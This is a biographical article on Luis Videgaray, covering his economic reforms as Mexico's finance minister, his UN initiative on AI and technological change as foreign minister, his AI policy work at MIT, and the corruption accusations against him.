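# Luis Videgaray: from Mexican finance and foreign minister to AI policy at MIT

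## What did Luis Videgaray do in Mexican government?

Luis Videgaray Caso, born in Mexico City in 1968, is an economist who served under President Enrique Peña Nieto as Mexico's finance minister from 2012 to 2016 and as its foreign minister in 2017 and 2018. Since July 2019 he has directed a project on artificial intelligence and geopolitics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned his doctorate in 1998. He trained in public finance rather than computing, and came to AI through diplomacy when Mexico pressed the United Nations to take up the subject while he was foreign minister. He had previously spent four years rewriting the rules for Mexico's oil, telephone and banking markets.

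He made his career in the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), whose youth wing he joined in 1987. The PRI, at first under other names, held the Mexican presidency from 1929 to 2000 and won it back with Peña Nieto in 2012. It has never kept to one economic doctrine. One of its presidents nationalised the oil industry in 1938, and another negotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with the United States and Canada in the early 1990s.

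### A thesis on oil money, and the road to the cabinet

Videgaray entered government in 1992, according to his curriculum vitae (2021), as an adviser on the staff of Pedro Aspe, then finance minister. He worked on privatising ports and modernising the electricity companies, and left in 1994 for MIT. His doctoral advisers were James Poterba, a public finance specialist, and Rudiger Dornbusch, who had explained why exchange rates overshoot.

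His thesis, *The fiscal response to oil shocks* (1998), examines why many oil-exporting governments spend the unplanned revenue from a price jump, when it would be prudent to save much of it in case the price falls again. Roberto Gutiérrez, an economist at the Metropolitan Autonomous University in Mexico City, summarizes Videgaray's political explanation in *La política fiscal antes y después del choque petrolero de 2014-2015* (2016). Some governments spend to stay in power. Where several parties share power, as in European coalitions, they settle on budgets that could be improved for some without hurting anyone. The left also tends to use a windfall to enlarge the state, while the right prefers to return it through tax cuts. Gutiérrez considers these ideas not entirely original and traces them to Videgaray's advisers and to Alberto Alesina, another economist of the same school.

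From 1998 to 2005 Videgaray worked at Protego, Aspe's consultancy and investment bank, where he set up the group that advised state and local governments on their debts. Its clients included the State of Mexico, the populous state around the capital. When Peña Nieto became the state's governor in September 2005, he made Videgaray his finance secretary. Videgaray refinanced the state's debt and raised its tax collection, then moved to the federal Congress in 2009 and chaired its budget committee. In 2011 he left to run two successful campaigns, the PRI's for governor of the State of Mexico and then Peña Nieto's for president.

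### The reforms

On 2 December 2012, the day after the new president took office, the government and the leaders of the three main parties signed the Pact for Mexico, a programme of reform, as Videgaray (2014) recounted in *The thinking behind Mexico's reforms*. The PRI had no majority of its own, and several of the planned changes required amending the constitution, so little would have passed without a deal. According to his curriculum vitae, Videgaray led the negotiations. Miguel Ángel Osorio Chong, who became interior minister, negotiated alongside him.

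Videgaray's ministry was responsible for the programme's tax and financial reforms. Gutiérrez writes that his office also drafted the other reforms during the government's first fourteen months, when he was in effect the president's chief adviser. Euromoney, in *Finance minister of the year 2014* (2014), likewise credited him with leading the central pieces of legislation and called his role in the energy and telecommunications reforms critical. His own curriculum vitae describes him a little more modestly, as "a key figure" in the energy reform, to which other ministers and Congress also contributed.

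The energy reform broke most sharply with the PRI's past. Constitutional amendments in December 2013 ended a 75-year state monopoly in oil and gas, and the laws of August 2014 let private companies explore, produce, transport and sell alongside Pemex, the state oil company, or share risks with it. Private generators could also sell electricity in competition with the state utility. In *Mexico Selected Issues and Analytical Notes*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Misch and Saborowski (2017) counted nearly 70 exploration and production firms that had entered the sector within a few years. Oil output still fell, from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2012 to about 2 million in 2017, though it had been projected in 2014 to reach 3 million by 2019. About half of the fall came from one ageing field, Cantarell, and new fields take years to start producing.

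The telecommunications reform opened the sector to foreign investors and created an independent regulator that could impose stricter rules on a dominant company than on its rivals. The dominant company was América Móvil, which in 2012 held about 70 percent of the mobile telephone market and 84 percent of mobile broadband. By 2016 those shares had fallen to 65 and 72 percent. Mobile broadband subscriptions rose from 12 to 61 per 100 inhabitants between 2011 and 2016. Prices also dropped steeply, which supporters of the reform cite most often, but more than half of the drop came before the reform. Misch and Saborowski report that telecommunications prices fell by 36 percent from the end of 2011 but by only 17 percent from the end of 2012.

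The financial reform made it easier for banks to seize collateral and for customers to switch banks, and it gave the state development banks more room to lend. Credit grew from 30 percent of GDP in 2013 to 37 percent in mid-2017. This was a real change, but well behind the pace the ministry had in mind. Its senior economist, Ernesto Revilla, had told Euromoney he would be comfortable with a ratio of 50 to 60 percent within ten years.

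The 2013 tax reform raised rates on higher incomes, introduced taxes on sugary drinks and junk food, taxed stock market gains at 10 percent and ended the lower sales tax in border regions. It was the reform least popular with business. Gutiérrez quotes the private sector's complaint that the tax policy undermined profits and enterprise.

Videgaray's curriculum vitae and the MIT News article *Visiting lecturer to spearhead project exploring the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2019) credit him with leading or shaping the drafting of Mexico's law on financial technology, an early attempt to regulate a new technology. The law required crowdfunding platforms and electronic payment firms to hold licences and let companies test new services under temporary permits. Congress gave the law final approval only in March 2018, a year and a half after he left the finance ministry, so his successors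 share the credit.

### When the oil price fell

The price of Mexican crude fell 61 percent between June 2014 and January 2015, to under 40 dollars a barrel. Videgaray, who had written his thesis about windfalls, now faced a price collapse. Gutiérrez used the thesis to criticize his record in the good years before it. While oil still sold at around 100 dollars, the government had let its deficit grow to 3.2 percent of GDP in 2014, the highest of the century to that point. Gutiérrez wrote that the spending boom was baffling to anyone who knew Videgaray's academic views.

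The charge is only partly fair. In a March 2014 interview with *The Economist*, Videgaray had defended the deficit as a temporary stimulus for a weak economy, which is different from spending a windfall just because the money is available. But the effect on the budget was much the same. When the oil price fell, Mexico had rising debt and little room to borrow more.

On 30 January 2015 the finance ministry cut that year's spending by 124.3 billion pesos, or 0.7 percent of GDP, and announced that it would build the 2016 budget from zero, justifying every item afresh. Videgaray explained the cut that year in *From reform to implementation*. He wrote that oil still supplied a third of budget revenue, but that net export earnings, the part exposed to the world price, supplied less than a tenth. He considered the oil price shock manageable and the cut a precaution to protect Mexico's access to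 capital markets. He expected only a marginal effect on growth and kept his forecast of 3.2 to 4.2 percent for the year, but the economy grew by 2.6 percent.

Gutiérrez objected to both the size of the cut and its composition. Mexico insures its oil exports each year with contracts that pay out when the price falls below a set level. He estimated that the 2015 contracts would bring in about 121 billion pesos after their cost, nearly as much as the cut, and argued that the government could have used that money to avoid cutting at all. The American economist Paul Krugman, visiting Mexico in April 2015, also said that the country should spend more. He pointed to Chile, which saves copper revenue in good years to spend in bad ones.

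The two sides also gave different accounts of what had been cut. Videgaray wrote that up to 65 percent of the federal government's cuts fell on running costs such as salaries, travel and consultants. Gutiérrez said 70 percent of the total cut fell on investment. Both can be right, because Videgaray's figure leaves out Pemex and the state electricity company. Those two companies bore 58 percent of the total cut, and Gutiérrez counts their share as investment. Gutiérrez's figure is the better guide to how the cut affected the economy.

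### What the reforms achieved

The Mexican government became less dependent on oil between 2013 and 2018, mostly because oil revenue fell. Jesus Cañas, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reported in *Mexico's Fiscal Reform Earns Mixed Reviews* (2019) that oil's share of government revenue dropped from 35 to 19 percent over those years, and he credited the tax reform. Non-oil tax revenue did rise, from 15 to 18 percent of GDP. But by his figures, total revenue went from 23 to 22 percent of GDP, which means that oil revenue halved, from about 8 percent of GDP to about 4. If oil revenue had held steady, the extra taxes alone would have reduced its share only to about 31 percent.

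The new taxes still mattered, because without them the state would have had nothing to replace that lost income. But Mexico still collected little tax. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, put its total tax revenue at 16.1 percent of GDP in 2018, the lowest of the group's 36 members and less than half their average. The OECD also said in its 2019 survey of Mexico that the reform had done little to reduce inequality in disposable income. Public spending on education and health shrank, on average, from year to year between 2014 and 2018, according to Cañas.

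Public debt rose while Videgaray was finance minister. Finance ministry figures in Gutiérrez's article show an increase from 37.7 percent of GDP in 2012 to 43.4 percent in 2014. The IMF measures debt differently and gets higher numbers. Its *Mexico 2017 Article IV Consultation* (2017) gives 58 percent for 2016, the year he left the ministry. The ratio fell to 54.3 percent in 2017, helped by a stronger peso and a large one-off transfer of central bank profits.

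The main disappointment was economic growth, which had also been the main promise. When the parties signed the pact, the government estimated that the reforms could raise growth to between 4 and 5 percent a year, from an average of 2.7 percent over the previous two decades. The economy grew 1.4 percent in 2013, 2.3 percent in 2014, 2.6 percent in 2015 and 2.3 percent in 2016.

Videgaray answered in 2015 that structural reforms are not meant to adjust growth from one quarter to the next, and that judging them would take years. Misch and Saborowski largely agreed. They argued that cheap oil and a weak world economy had hidden the gains, and cited research on rich countries in which a major market reform clearly affects output only after three years and has its full effect after about seven. But in that research the full effect raises GDP by a total of 1.5 percent, or roughly 0.2 points a year.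 Mexico passed several such reforms at once, but the official promise still looks high by comparison, and the IMF economists conceded that early estimates may have been optimistic. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in December 2018, cut the energy reform short before seven years had passed by stopping the auctions of oil fields.

Gutiérrez's deeper objection was to the view of Videgaray's ministry that Mexico grew slowly because its productivity was stagnant. Following the economist Jaime Ros, Gutiérrez thought that slow growth kept productivity down. If so, cutting public investment in 2015 worked against the reforms, since private companies had made plain that they would not fill the gap. The national figures cannot settle this, because the oil shock hit before most of the reforms had taken effect. Videgaray wrote in 2015 that even higher growth would not be enough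 without the rule of law and public trust in institutions, a position close to that of the IMF and the critics.

### Trump's visit and the foreign ministry

On 31 August 2016, Peña Nieto received Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for US president, in Mexico City. Trump was campaigning on a promise to make Mexico pay for a border wall, and the invitation caused an outcry in Mexico. Videgaray resigned on 7 September. The government later acknowledged that the meeting had been his idea.

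After Trump won the election, the same contacts that had led to Videgaray's departure as finance minister brought him back into government. Peña Nieto appointed him foreign minister on 4 January 2017, two weeks before Trump's inauguration. In his first speech, Videgaray rejected both confrontation and "shameful submission" and ruled out any Mexican payment for the wall.

Videgaray dealt with the White House through Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser. The two had been in contact since 2016 and later went into business together. In February 2017 CBS News reported, citing Mexican officials, that they had helped rewrite parts of a Trump speech about the wall. The White House denied it.

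The largest task was renegotiating NAFTA, which Trump had threatened to leave. Talks began in August 2017 with a plan for seven rounds by the end of the year, but continued well into 2018. The IMF blamed the uncertainty for weak investment in Mexico. On 3 May 2018, during the talks, Videgaray returned to MIT to speak about relations between the two countries. The three governments signed a successor agreement, the USMCA, on 30 November 2018, the last day of Peña Nieto's term. Videgaray's curriculum vitae lists the renegotiation among the things he led. The economy minister, Ildefonso Guajardo, headed the trade negotiators, while Videgaray managed the political relationship with Washington.

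He also helped found the Lima Group, a group of a dozen countries in the Americas formed in August 2017 to press for the restoration of democracy in Venezuela. He took part in efforts to broker talks between the opposition and the government of Nicolás Maduro, who was still in power when Videgaray left office. In March 2019 the University of California, San Diego, made him a visiting fellow to discuss US–Mexican relations.

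## How did artificial intelligence enter his work as foreign minister?

Videgaray's largest task as foreign minister was dealing with Washington. He came to AI through a campaign at the United Nations in New York that Mexican officials had begun before he joined the ministry. From 6 to 8 December 2016, while he was out of government, Mexico held a meeting of experts in Mexico City. The meeting's report, the United Nations' *Expert Group Meeting on Exponential Technological Change, Automation, and Their Policy Implications* (2016), lists the UN's economic department and its regional commission for Latin America as co-organisers. The experts recommended that governments, scientists, economists and companies work together on how emerging technologies would affect the Sustainable Development Goals.

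The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, with 169 narrower targets, that UN member states adopted in September 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. They include ending hunger, clean energy and decent work. The goals are not legally binding, but UN agencies plan much of their development work around them. A country that wanted the UN to take up a new subject therefore had good reason to present it as an SDG issue, as Mexico did.

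### The resolution of December 2017

Mexico's ambassador to the UN, Juan José Gómez Camacho, ran the campaign in New York and described it in the *UN Chronicle* in 2018. In 2017 Mexico formed a core group of countries interested in what it called exponential technological change. The group had 25 members by December and 34 a year later. Mexico also secured a new item on the General Assembly's agenda, and in October 2017 it presented a draft resolution.

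Mexico's draft resolution came under a UN General Assembly agenda item called "Impact of exponential technological change on sustainable development and peace". The draft's final title changed "exponential" to "rapid" and dropped "peace", leaving only the SDGs. The UN's official record, *75ª sesión plenaria* (2017), shows that the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 22 December 2017, as resolution 72/242. Mexico's 36 co-sponsors included Britain, Canada, France, Israel and Brazil, but not the United States or China, the two leading developers of AI.

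The Assembly asked for fairly little. It encouraged governments to study how fast-changing technologies affected the SDGs and to draw up national strategies. It also asked two existing UN bodies, the Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Geneva and the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, to study those effects too. UN members had set up the mechanism in 2015 to apply technology to the goals. It was to present its findings in June 2018 at its yearly forum on science, technology and innovation, in a session on rapid technological change. Gómez Camacho told the Assembly that it would then return to the subject at its next annual session.

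Mexico had wanted more than a forum session. Japan's delegate said the draft had originally provided for a new group of experts, but negotiators settled on the session to avoid duplicating existing bodies. The two UN bodies had to do their work within existing resources, and Japan accepted the session on the understanding that its funding would come from outside the regular budget.

The United States joined the consensus but said the subject did not deserve a separate track in the Assembly. Its delegate did not read the text as guaranteeing the item a place on the next year's agenda. She also distanced her government from a passage on access to technology, which it feared could encourage transfers of intellectual property on terms the owners had not agreed to. The European Union was friendlier and welcomed Mexico's commitment to keep politics out of the discussion, but it too wanted the discussion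 to continue in the existing forums.

Gómez Camacho presented the result as the start of a dialogue. He said its aim was to understand and deal with the effects of technological development, not to limit or regulate it. That assurance probably made consensus easier, and it also meant that Mexico had brought AI to the UN without proposing any rules for it.

### Experts and forums in 2018

The resolution gave Mexico a reason to keep convening experts, and a second group met in Mexico City on 26 and 27 April 2018, this time with AI in the meeting's title. The United Nations' *Expert Group Meeting on Rapid Technological Change, Artificial Intelligence, Automation* (2018), which presents their conclusions, is much bolder than the resolution. The experts judged that by 2030 technological change could affect societies more pervasively than climate change, but they gave no estimate to support the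 comparison. They also thought technological change could help avert the worst of global warming. They thought AI could raise productivity drastically, but could also widen inequality within and between countries and concentrate knowledge and wealth.

Their recommendations were more practical. They wanted each country to bring universities, companies and civil society together to design a national strategy, and to invest heavily in education and its own technological capabilities. For the UN, they proposed a periodic report on AI and automation, an inventory of public policies, and a network of "observatories" linked to universities and laboratories to give governments current information. The observatories would have partly replaced the expert group that Mexico had given up in December.

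Mexico and Japan co-chaired the science and technology forum on 5 and 6 June 2018, the first to discuss rapid technological change. In its cautious initial findings, the UN said that countries should act early and that it should help them identify good policies.

Before the forum opened, Mexico's mission held a breakfast discussion on AI, with Miguel Ruiz Cabañas, the vice-minister for multilateral affairs, as its principal guest. The mission's briefing note, the United Nations' *Rapid Technological Change, Artificial Intelligence, Automation and their policy implications*, stated that AI had already automated 58 percent of jobs, which cannot have been true in 2018. The mission may have misreported an estimate of jobs that machines might one day take over, since Gómez Camacho's article cites World Bank figures for the share of jobs "susceptible" to automation of 57 percent in the OECD countries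 and 85 percent in Ethiopia. The article adds that low wages and slow adoption could soften the effect in developing countries, but the figures help explain why Mexico presented automation as a development problem and not only as a worry for rich economies.

### The speech of 18 October 2018

Videgaray addressed the UN General Assembly on 18 October 2018, in a debate on rapid technological change called by the Assembly's president, María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador. He spoke first among the member states. The Mexican mission published his address as Videgaray (2018), *Intervención del Secretario de Relaciones Exteriores, Dr. Luis Videgaray Caso*. He began with a caravan of Honduran migrants approaching Mexico's southern border, for whom his government had requested help from the UN refugee agency.

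When he turned to technology, he argued that the world was changing at an exponential rate while public policy developed at a linear one. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. If he was right, the gap between technology and policy would widen every year, even if governments never slowed down. He gave no measurements for either rate, so the contrast is more a warning than a finding. It led to his main practical point, that governments should anticipate harm rather than wait to repair it.

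He said that Mexico had gone through the SDGs one by one, noting how each new technology might help or hinder them, and gave AI as an example. It could make companies more efficient and cut their costs, leaving more capital for innovation. That would advance the targets on productivity, business growth and research. But it could also replace human labour and abruptly put millions of people out of work. He cited Target 8.3, which concerns decent work and the growth of small firms, as one that AI could both help and hinder. He said Mexico had done the same exercise for blockchain, nanotechnology and biotechnology.

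Videgaray also spoke of risks beyond jobs, saying that those carried by the new technologies might even be existential for humanity. He later called AI in particular an "evolutionary and existential" challenge. He did not describe how such a disaster might happen, and most of the speech is about development. Still, it was an unusual thing for a foreign minister to say in 2018. He recalled in 2024 that as late as 2020 a room of computer scientists would have shown little interest in existential risk.

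He sided with neither the optimists nor the pessimists, and thought the outcome would depend on decisions that humanity had to make together. He therefore concluded that the United Nations, especially the General Assembly, was the most important forum for the debate. That does not follow as directly as he suggested, because a problem that concerns every country can still be easier to handle in a smaller or more technical body, as the United States and the European Union had in effect argued ten months earlier. He also wanted to use technology for the SDGs without limiting or slowing innovation, but did not explain how governments could avoid doing either if one of the existential risks he had mentioned turned out to be real.

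Other speakers differed on this point. The news service of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, reported that Espinosa called for robust regulatory frameworks for AI (IISD (2018)). India wanted a serious discussion of whether some areas needed international governance, while Switzerland preferred rules friendly to innovation. Several countries were more worried about being left behind. Georgia's delegate expected developing and transition economies to suffer most from automation, and Cuba's wanted rich countries to pay for wider access to technology.

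Videgaray also announced in the speech that Mexico had become one of the first ten countries with a national AI strategy. He credited the strategy to the office that coordinated digital policy under the president, which had presented it that year. He said it aimed at a suitable framework for governing AI, which the office would develop through dialogue between different sectors. Peña Nieto's term had six weeks left, so the next government would have to complete any such framework.

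### AI enters the text

Mexico was already negotiating a second resolution when Videgaray spoke. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 73/17 on 26 November 2018, four days before he left office. It mentions AI by name and covers the 169 targets as well as the 17 goals, which allows a more exact analysis of the kind he sketched in October.

Most of its requests were again for studies and meetings. The Assembly asked the same two bodies for updated findings and invited them to coordinate their work better, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts 8 Resolutions Promoting Cooperation with Regional Groups*. More importantly, the Assembly invited its president to hold a high-level debate on the subject during the session that began in 2019, and put the item on the following session's agenda. Mexico thus obtained much of the continuing place for the subject in the Assembly that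 the United States had opposed in 2017, but still no expert body.

Gómez Camacho presented this resolution, as he had the first. He and his colleagues did most of the visible work, including the core group and the negotiations. While Videgaray was their minister, the initiative grew from a meeting of experts into two resolutions. He attended a discussion on the subject at a World Economic Forum centre in Silicon Valley in May 2018 and made Mexico's case in October. He can fairly be called the initiative's political sponsor and most senior advocate, but he did not originate it, since the first meeting took place before his appointment.

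### Was the initiative rejected?

In a 2024 Princeton webinar with Brunnermeier on how to regulate AI, Videgaray opened with a photograph of himself speaking at the UN. He said that in 2017 Mexico had promoted an initiative to share knowledge and good practice on AI, particularly with poorer countries. By his account, he spoke to an almost empty room, and the initiative "was rejected" because people at the UN did not consider artificial intelligence a serious term. He said that to many of them it sounded like something out of the *Terminator* films.

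The Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution in December 2017, and no country voted against it. Mexico did not get the expert group, however, and the objections on record are about duplication, funding and intellectual property. Gómez Camacho spoke of AI when he introduced the draft, saying it was leading the world into a new industrial revolution, and none of the delegates who spoke after him objected to the term.

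His memory of the term itself has more support. Resolution 72/242, available in Japanese translation as the UN General Assembly's *持続可能な開発目標の達成に関する急速な科学技術の変化の影響* (2018), does not mention artificial intelligence. Its closest passage describes how new technologies, especially automation, could transform and disrupt the labour market. Delegates may well have resisted the term in private, where UN members do most of their bargaining. But neither Mexico's own title for the agenda item nor the title of the 2016 meeting included AI, so its absence from the resolution is weak evidence that anyone removed it.

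The claim about the empty room is harder to check. Gómez Camacho spoke for Mexico at the meeting that adopted the resolution. If the photograph came from the October 2018 debate, the audience may have been small, but twenty countries took part. It seems that the initiative passed in a weakened form, possibly after some mockery of its subject, and that Videgaray shortened the story for his listeners. The short version exaggerates how much attitudes have changed since 2017, because by the end of 2018 the Assembly had included AI in a resolution at Mexico's request.

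### The agenda item after 2018

The resolutions led to some of the work they called for. In May 2019 the commission in Geneva considered UNCTAD's *The impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development* (2019), a report the UN Secretary-General had prepared in response to resolution 72/242. In July 2023, after the government that had proposed the item had left office, the Assembly adopted another resolution and agreed to keep discussing the topic.

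Mexico submitted another draft on 15 August 2025, when a party opposed to the PRI had governed the country for almost seven years. The draft, *Impact of rapid technological change* (UN General Assembly, 2025), addresses AI far more directly than the 2017 text. It calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI, with full and equal representation for developing countries and an important role for the UN. It also commits members to narrowing the AI gap between and within countries, and encourages the use of open AI models. Much of the rest concerns older problems, such as the 2.6 billion people without internet access.

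The Assembly adopted the resolution on 5 September 2025 by 157 votes to 2, with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's library record. By then Mexico's agenda item was no longer the obvious place to address AI, because the Assembly had passed two resolutions devoted to it in 2024. One was on safe and trustworthy systems and the other on helping countries build their own capacity, and the Mexican draft cites both.

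## What was he hired to do at MIT, and why did some there object?

Videgaray started work at MIT in July 2019, seven months after leaving office. His subject there was rivalry between states, though Mexico had promised at the United Nations to keep politics out of the discussion of AI. He took three posts at once: senior lecturer at the Sloan School of Management, MIT's business school; distinguished fellow of the Internet Policy Research Initiative; and director of the new AI Policy for the World Project (AIPW), a joint venture of Sloan and the Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing. MIT had recently founded the college with 350 million dollars from Schwarzman, an American financier.

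MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, said the university wanted the college to examine how advanced computing affects society, and he welcomed the project as a start. MIT News introduced Videgaray as an expert in geopolitics and AI policy. His years as foreign minister supported the claim to expertise in geopolitics, but the claim to expertise in AI policy rested mostly on the UN initiative.

### A year's work on AI and geopolitics

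More than 20 countries already had AI strategies in 2019, but Videgaray thought those strategies left out how AI and geopolitics affect each other. He wanted researchers from across MIT to work out which policies would suit countries in different positions in the world, including poor countries that would adopt AI without developing it. Three principles were to guide the work: democratic values, diversity and inclusion, and de-escalation.

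The project's work on democratic values would cover whether AI could threaten democracy. Videgaray said that some governments were adopting AI for social control, and he worried most about countries with weak institutions. He also saw a difficulty for governments that protect personal data. AI developers need data, so countries that hardly restrict its use may gain an edge, which gives stricter countries a reason to loosen their rules.

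Diversity and inclusion referred mainly to countries. Videgaray said every country would feel both the benefits and the harms of AI, but many had no part in the discussion. He also wanted to settle whether each policy would work best in a single American state, in a national government or at the UN.

Videgaray responded to talk of an AI "arms race" by calling for de-escalation. He considered thinking in those terms dangerous in itself, because governments that put winning first would care less about privacy, bias and the transparency of algorithms.

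These aims are hard to reconcile. A project that defends liberal democracy has to criticise governments that use AI to control their citizens. Videgaray named none, but China was the obvious case, and it was also one of the two countries whose rivalry he hoped to calm. He did not explain how the project would pursue both aims.

He planned the AIPW as a one-year project, ending in a report with practical recommendations for national and local governments, companies, international organisations and universities, including MIT. A conference at MIT in spring 2020 would cover the first findings. The project would explore what international agreements might contain but would not draft them. Videgaray hoped decision-makers in government and business would comment on the research. He was also to teach at Sloan alongside Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the IMF, and to lecture mainly on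 the project's themes.

### The AI Policy Forum

Videgaray kept the title of AIPW director well beyond the planned year. He used it on 19 February 2020 at a public event on the MIT campus, which The Boston Calendar (2020) advertised as a conversation with him. He still used it in January 2023, when he spoke on geopolitics and AI policy at an event of MIT's Industrial Liaison Program, which connects companies with the university's researchers, according to the event programme (MIT ILP, 2023).

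By then Videgaray also co-chaired the AI Policy Forum, which the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing formed in late 2020 to turn general principles for AI into policies that governments could carry out. His co-chairs were Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist, and Asu Ozdaglar, who headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Videgaray was the only one of the three who had run a ministry. In the college's *Q&A* (2022), the co-chairs discussed how AI was affecting different sectors and why people still needed to learn what effective AI policy looks like in practice.

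Part of the Forum's work was divided by sector, and Madry also co-chaired a task force on finance. The three co-chairs organised a summit on 28 September 2022, which MIT News previewed in an interview with them. Speakers included Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The trade publication OODA Loop (2022) listed videos of the panels among the Forum's public resources. The Forum also held at least two symposiums.

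At one Forum summit Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, described the risk that many financial technology companies might build their products on the same AI system. That system would then be "every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange", he said, in a remark the MIT AI Policy Forum reproduced from Politico. This risk had received little attention in general principles for AI, which often concern how a system treats the people it makes decisions about. Even if each company treated its customers well, one failure would hit all the companies together. A financial regulator can act on a problem that specific, for instance by asking companies which systems they depend on.

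### The letter of September 2020

On 9 September 2020, four recent Mexican graduates of MIT called on the university to end all three of Videgaray's appointments. They made the demand in an open letter, *Why Luis Videgaray must leave MIT*, which they wrote with help from current students and published in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. They began by recalling the scandal over the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had led the director of MIT's Media Lab to leave a year earlier. The comparison was loose, because Epstein had a criminal conviction and Videgaray did not.

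MIT had hired Videgaray to explore the best AI policies for countries around the world and how they could uphold democracy. The graduates acknowledged that a judge might never find against him, but they thought that so many credible accusations of corruption raised serious doubts about his moral authority to do that job. They added that by keeping him, MIT was damaging its authority on ethics and risked telling politicians everywhere that they could abuse power and then get an important post at an American university.

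This argument has some force because it is specific to the AIPW. The same accusations would have mattered less for someone teaching a course on oil revenue. But the argument depends heavily on how strong the accusations were, and the graduates' list was uneven. It mixed press investigations with formal complaints, and claims about Videgaray with claims about ministries he had led. For example, it included irregularities that auditors had found in foreign ministry money for Mexican consulates, which are not evidence against the minister himself. It also included a complaint about a highway concession that the State of Mexico had granted in 2008, when he was its finance secretary. By the graduates' own account, federal prosecutors had confirmed that the concession was illegal but not that he was complicit.

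The graduates also mentioned Schwarzman in passing. In November 2018 Videgaray, as foreign minister, had awarded him the Order of the Aztec Eagle, Mexico's highest honour for foreigners. Eight months later Videgaray was directing a project at the college founded with Schwarzman's gift. The graduates offered no evidence that the two events were connected.

The graduates collected signatures on a page called *Tell MIT*. Four organisations signed, including the MIT Latino Cultural Center and Graduate Students for a Healthy MIT, as did dozens of people who gave their affiliation as MIT. The objection clearly had support on campus, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much, because anyone could add a name. One signatory is Tom Marvolo Riddle, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and another signed as Andrés Manuel López Obrador, an alumnus with a doctorate.

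### MIT's reply

MIT's leaders replied in the same newspaper on 17 September. In *Provost and deans of Sloan and College of Computing respond to letter*, Schmidt, Schmittlein and Huttenlocher (2020) called Videgaray a valuable contributor whose understanding of policymaking helped their work. David Schmittlein was the dean of Sloan and Daniel Huttenlocher the dean of the computing college. The three wrote that Videgaray had given MIT regular and forthright updates on the legal reviews of Peña Nieto's administration, and that MIT was watching the situation closely. They pointed out that nobody had filed charges against him, and said he remained welcome.

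The provost and deans had a good reason not to dismiss him. The gravest accusation was only weeks old and came from a defendant hoping for a lighter sentence. A university that removes people because of accusations alone gives a lot of power to anyone willing to make one. But the absence of charges did not resolve the graduates' objection, since they had already granted that he might never be convicted. The three leaders did not say what standard the director of a project on AI and democracy should meet, or what they would have to learn to change their minds.

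They referred to a public statement in which Videgaray had defended his record. He had published one in August, before the graduates' letter, in response to the accusations from Mexico. When someone asked him in public that February about his role in the scandals, he admitted to some mistakes in office but defended his record as a whole, as Euronews (2021) later reported.

### Emilio Lozoya's testimony

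The defendant was Emilio Lozoya, who had run Pemex, the state oil company, while Videgaray was finance minister and sat on its board. Lozoya had been on the run for months when Spanish police arrested him in February 2020. Spain extradited him in July, after he agreed to cooperate with Mexican prosecutors. They accused him of taking millions of dollars in bribes from Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, and of corruption in Pemex's purchase of a fertiliser plant at an inflated price.

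Lozoya told the prosecutors that he had acted on orders from Peña Nieto and Videgaray. According to the Associated Press (2020), he said they had told him to spend 4 million dollars from Odebrecht on foreign consultants for the 2012 presidential campaign, which Videgaray managed. He also said they had later directed him to bribe lawmakers, including five senators, to support energy and other reforms. The bribery claim concerns a central part of Videgaray's record, because the PRI needed opposition votes to pass those reforms.

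Videgaray called the accusations "false, absurd, inconsistent and reckless" in his August statement, which Mexico News Daily's *Lozoya blaming others to protect himself* quoted. He said Lozoya had invented them to escape the consequences of his own actions. He added that the two were widely known to have been on bad terms over how Lozoya had managed Pemex and what he had tried to do with the energy reform. He offered to answer any call from the authorities.

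Lozoya had been close enough to both men to know what happened, but he also had a strong motive to blame someone more senior. The government also had an interest in the case, because López Obrador had made fighting corruption the centrepiece of his presidency. Luis Rubio, head of the think tank México Evalúa, complained that the president had turned it into a political issue and would prosecute only his enemies. Lozoya's story may be true, but it needs support from other evidence.

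Federal prosecutors investigated, and on 3 November 2020 President López Obrador said that a judge had refused their request for a warrant to arrest Videgaray. He said the judge had found the request poorly drafted or not sufficiently supported by evidence. He did not know whether prosecutors could correct it and try again, or what the charges were, though he had read that they included treason. The attorney general's office said that no judge had notified it of a refusal.

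No court has convicted Videgaray of anything that Lozoya alleged, and Lozoya's own case is unfinished. In 2024 a federal judge excluded bank records that Switzerland had sent to Mexico, because prosecutors had not first obtained a Mexican judge's permission. Maza (2026) reported in September, in *SCJN atrae caso Emilio Lozoya sobre validez de pruebas financieras de Suiza*, that the Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether they needed that permission or whether the legal assistance treaty between the two countries is enough. Prosecutors argue that the records are admissible. The ruling will concern the evidence against Lozoya, not any charge against Videgaray.

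The lawyer for a second former colleague, Rosario Robles, also accused Videgaray in 2020, claiming that he had used embezzled government money to help finance election campaigns. Robles, a former social development minister, was in jail awaiting trial over the alleged diversion of up to 260 million dollars in public funds. Videgaray called the claim "completely false" and said that defendants were trying to save themselves by blaming him, according to an Associated Press report on the Canadian radio station CJME's website. The PRI denied any illicit financing and said that the compulsory audits of its campaigns supported its denial. Robles wrote the same day that statements had gone out without her agreement, which weakened the accusation considerably.

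### The house and the asset declarations

The graduates also cited what they called the irregular purchase of a luxury home from Grupo Higa, a construction company with government ties. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the purchase in December 2014, when Videgaray was finance minister. He replied that he had bought the house on market terms before he joined the cabinet, and denied any conflict of interest. The ministry that polices the conduct of public officials investigated and cleared him in August 2015, but many Mexicans did not regard the inquiry as independent because the minister in charge owed his job to Peña Nieto, whose wife had also bought a house from a Grupo Higa company.

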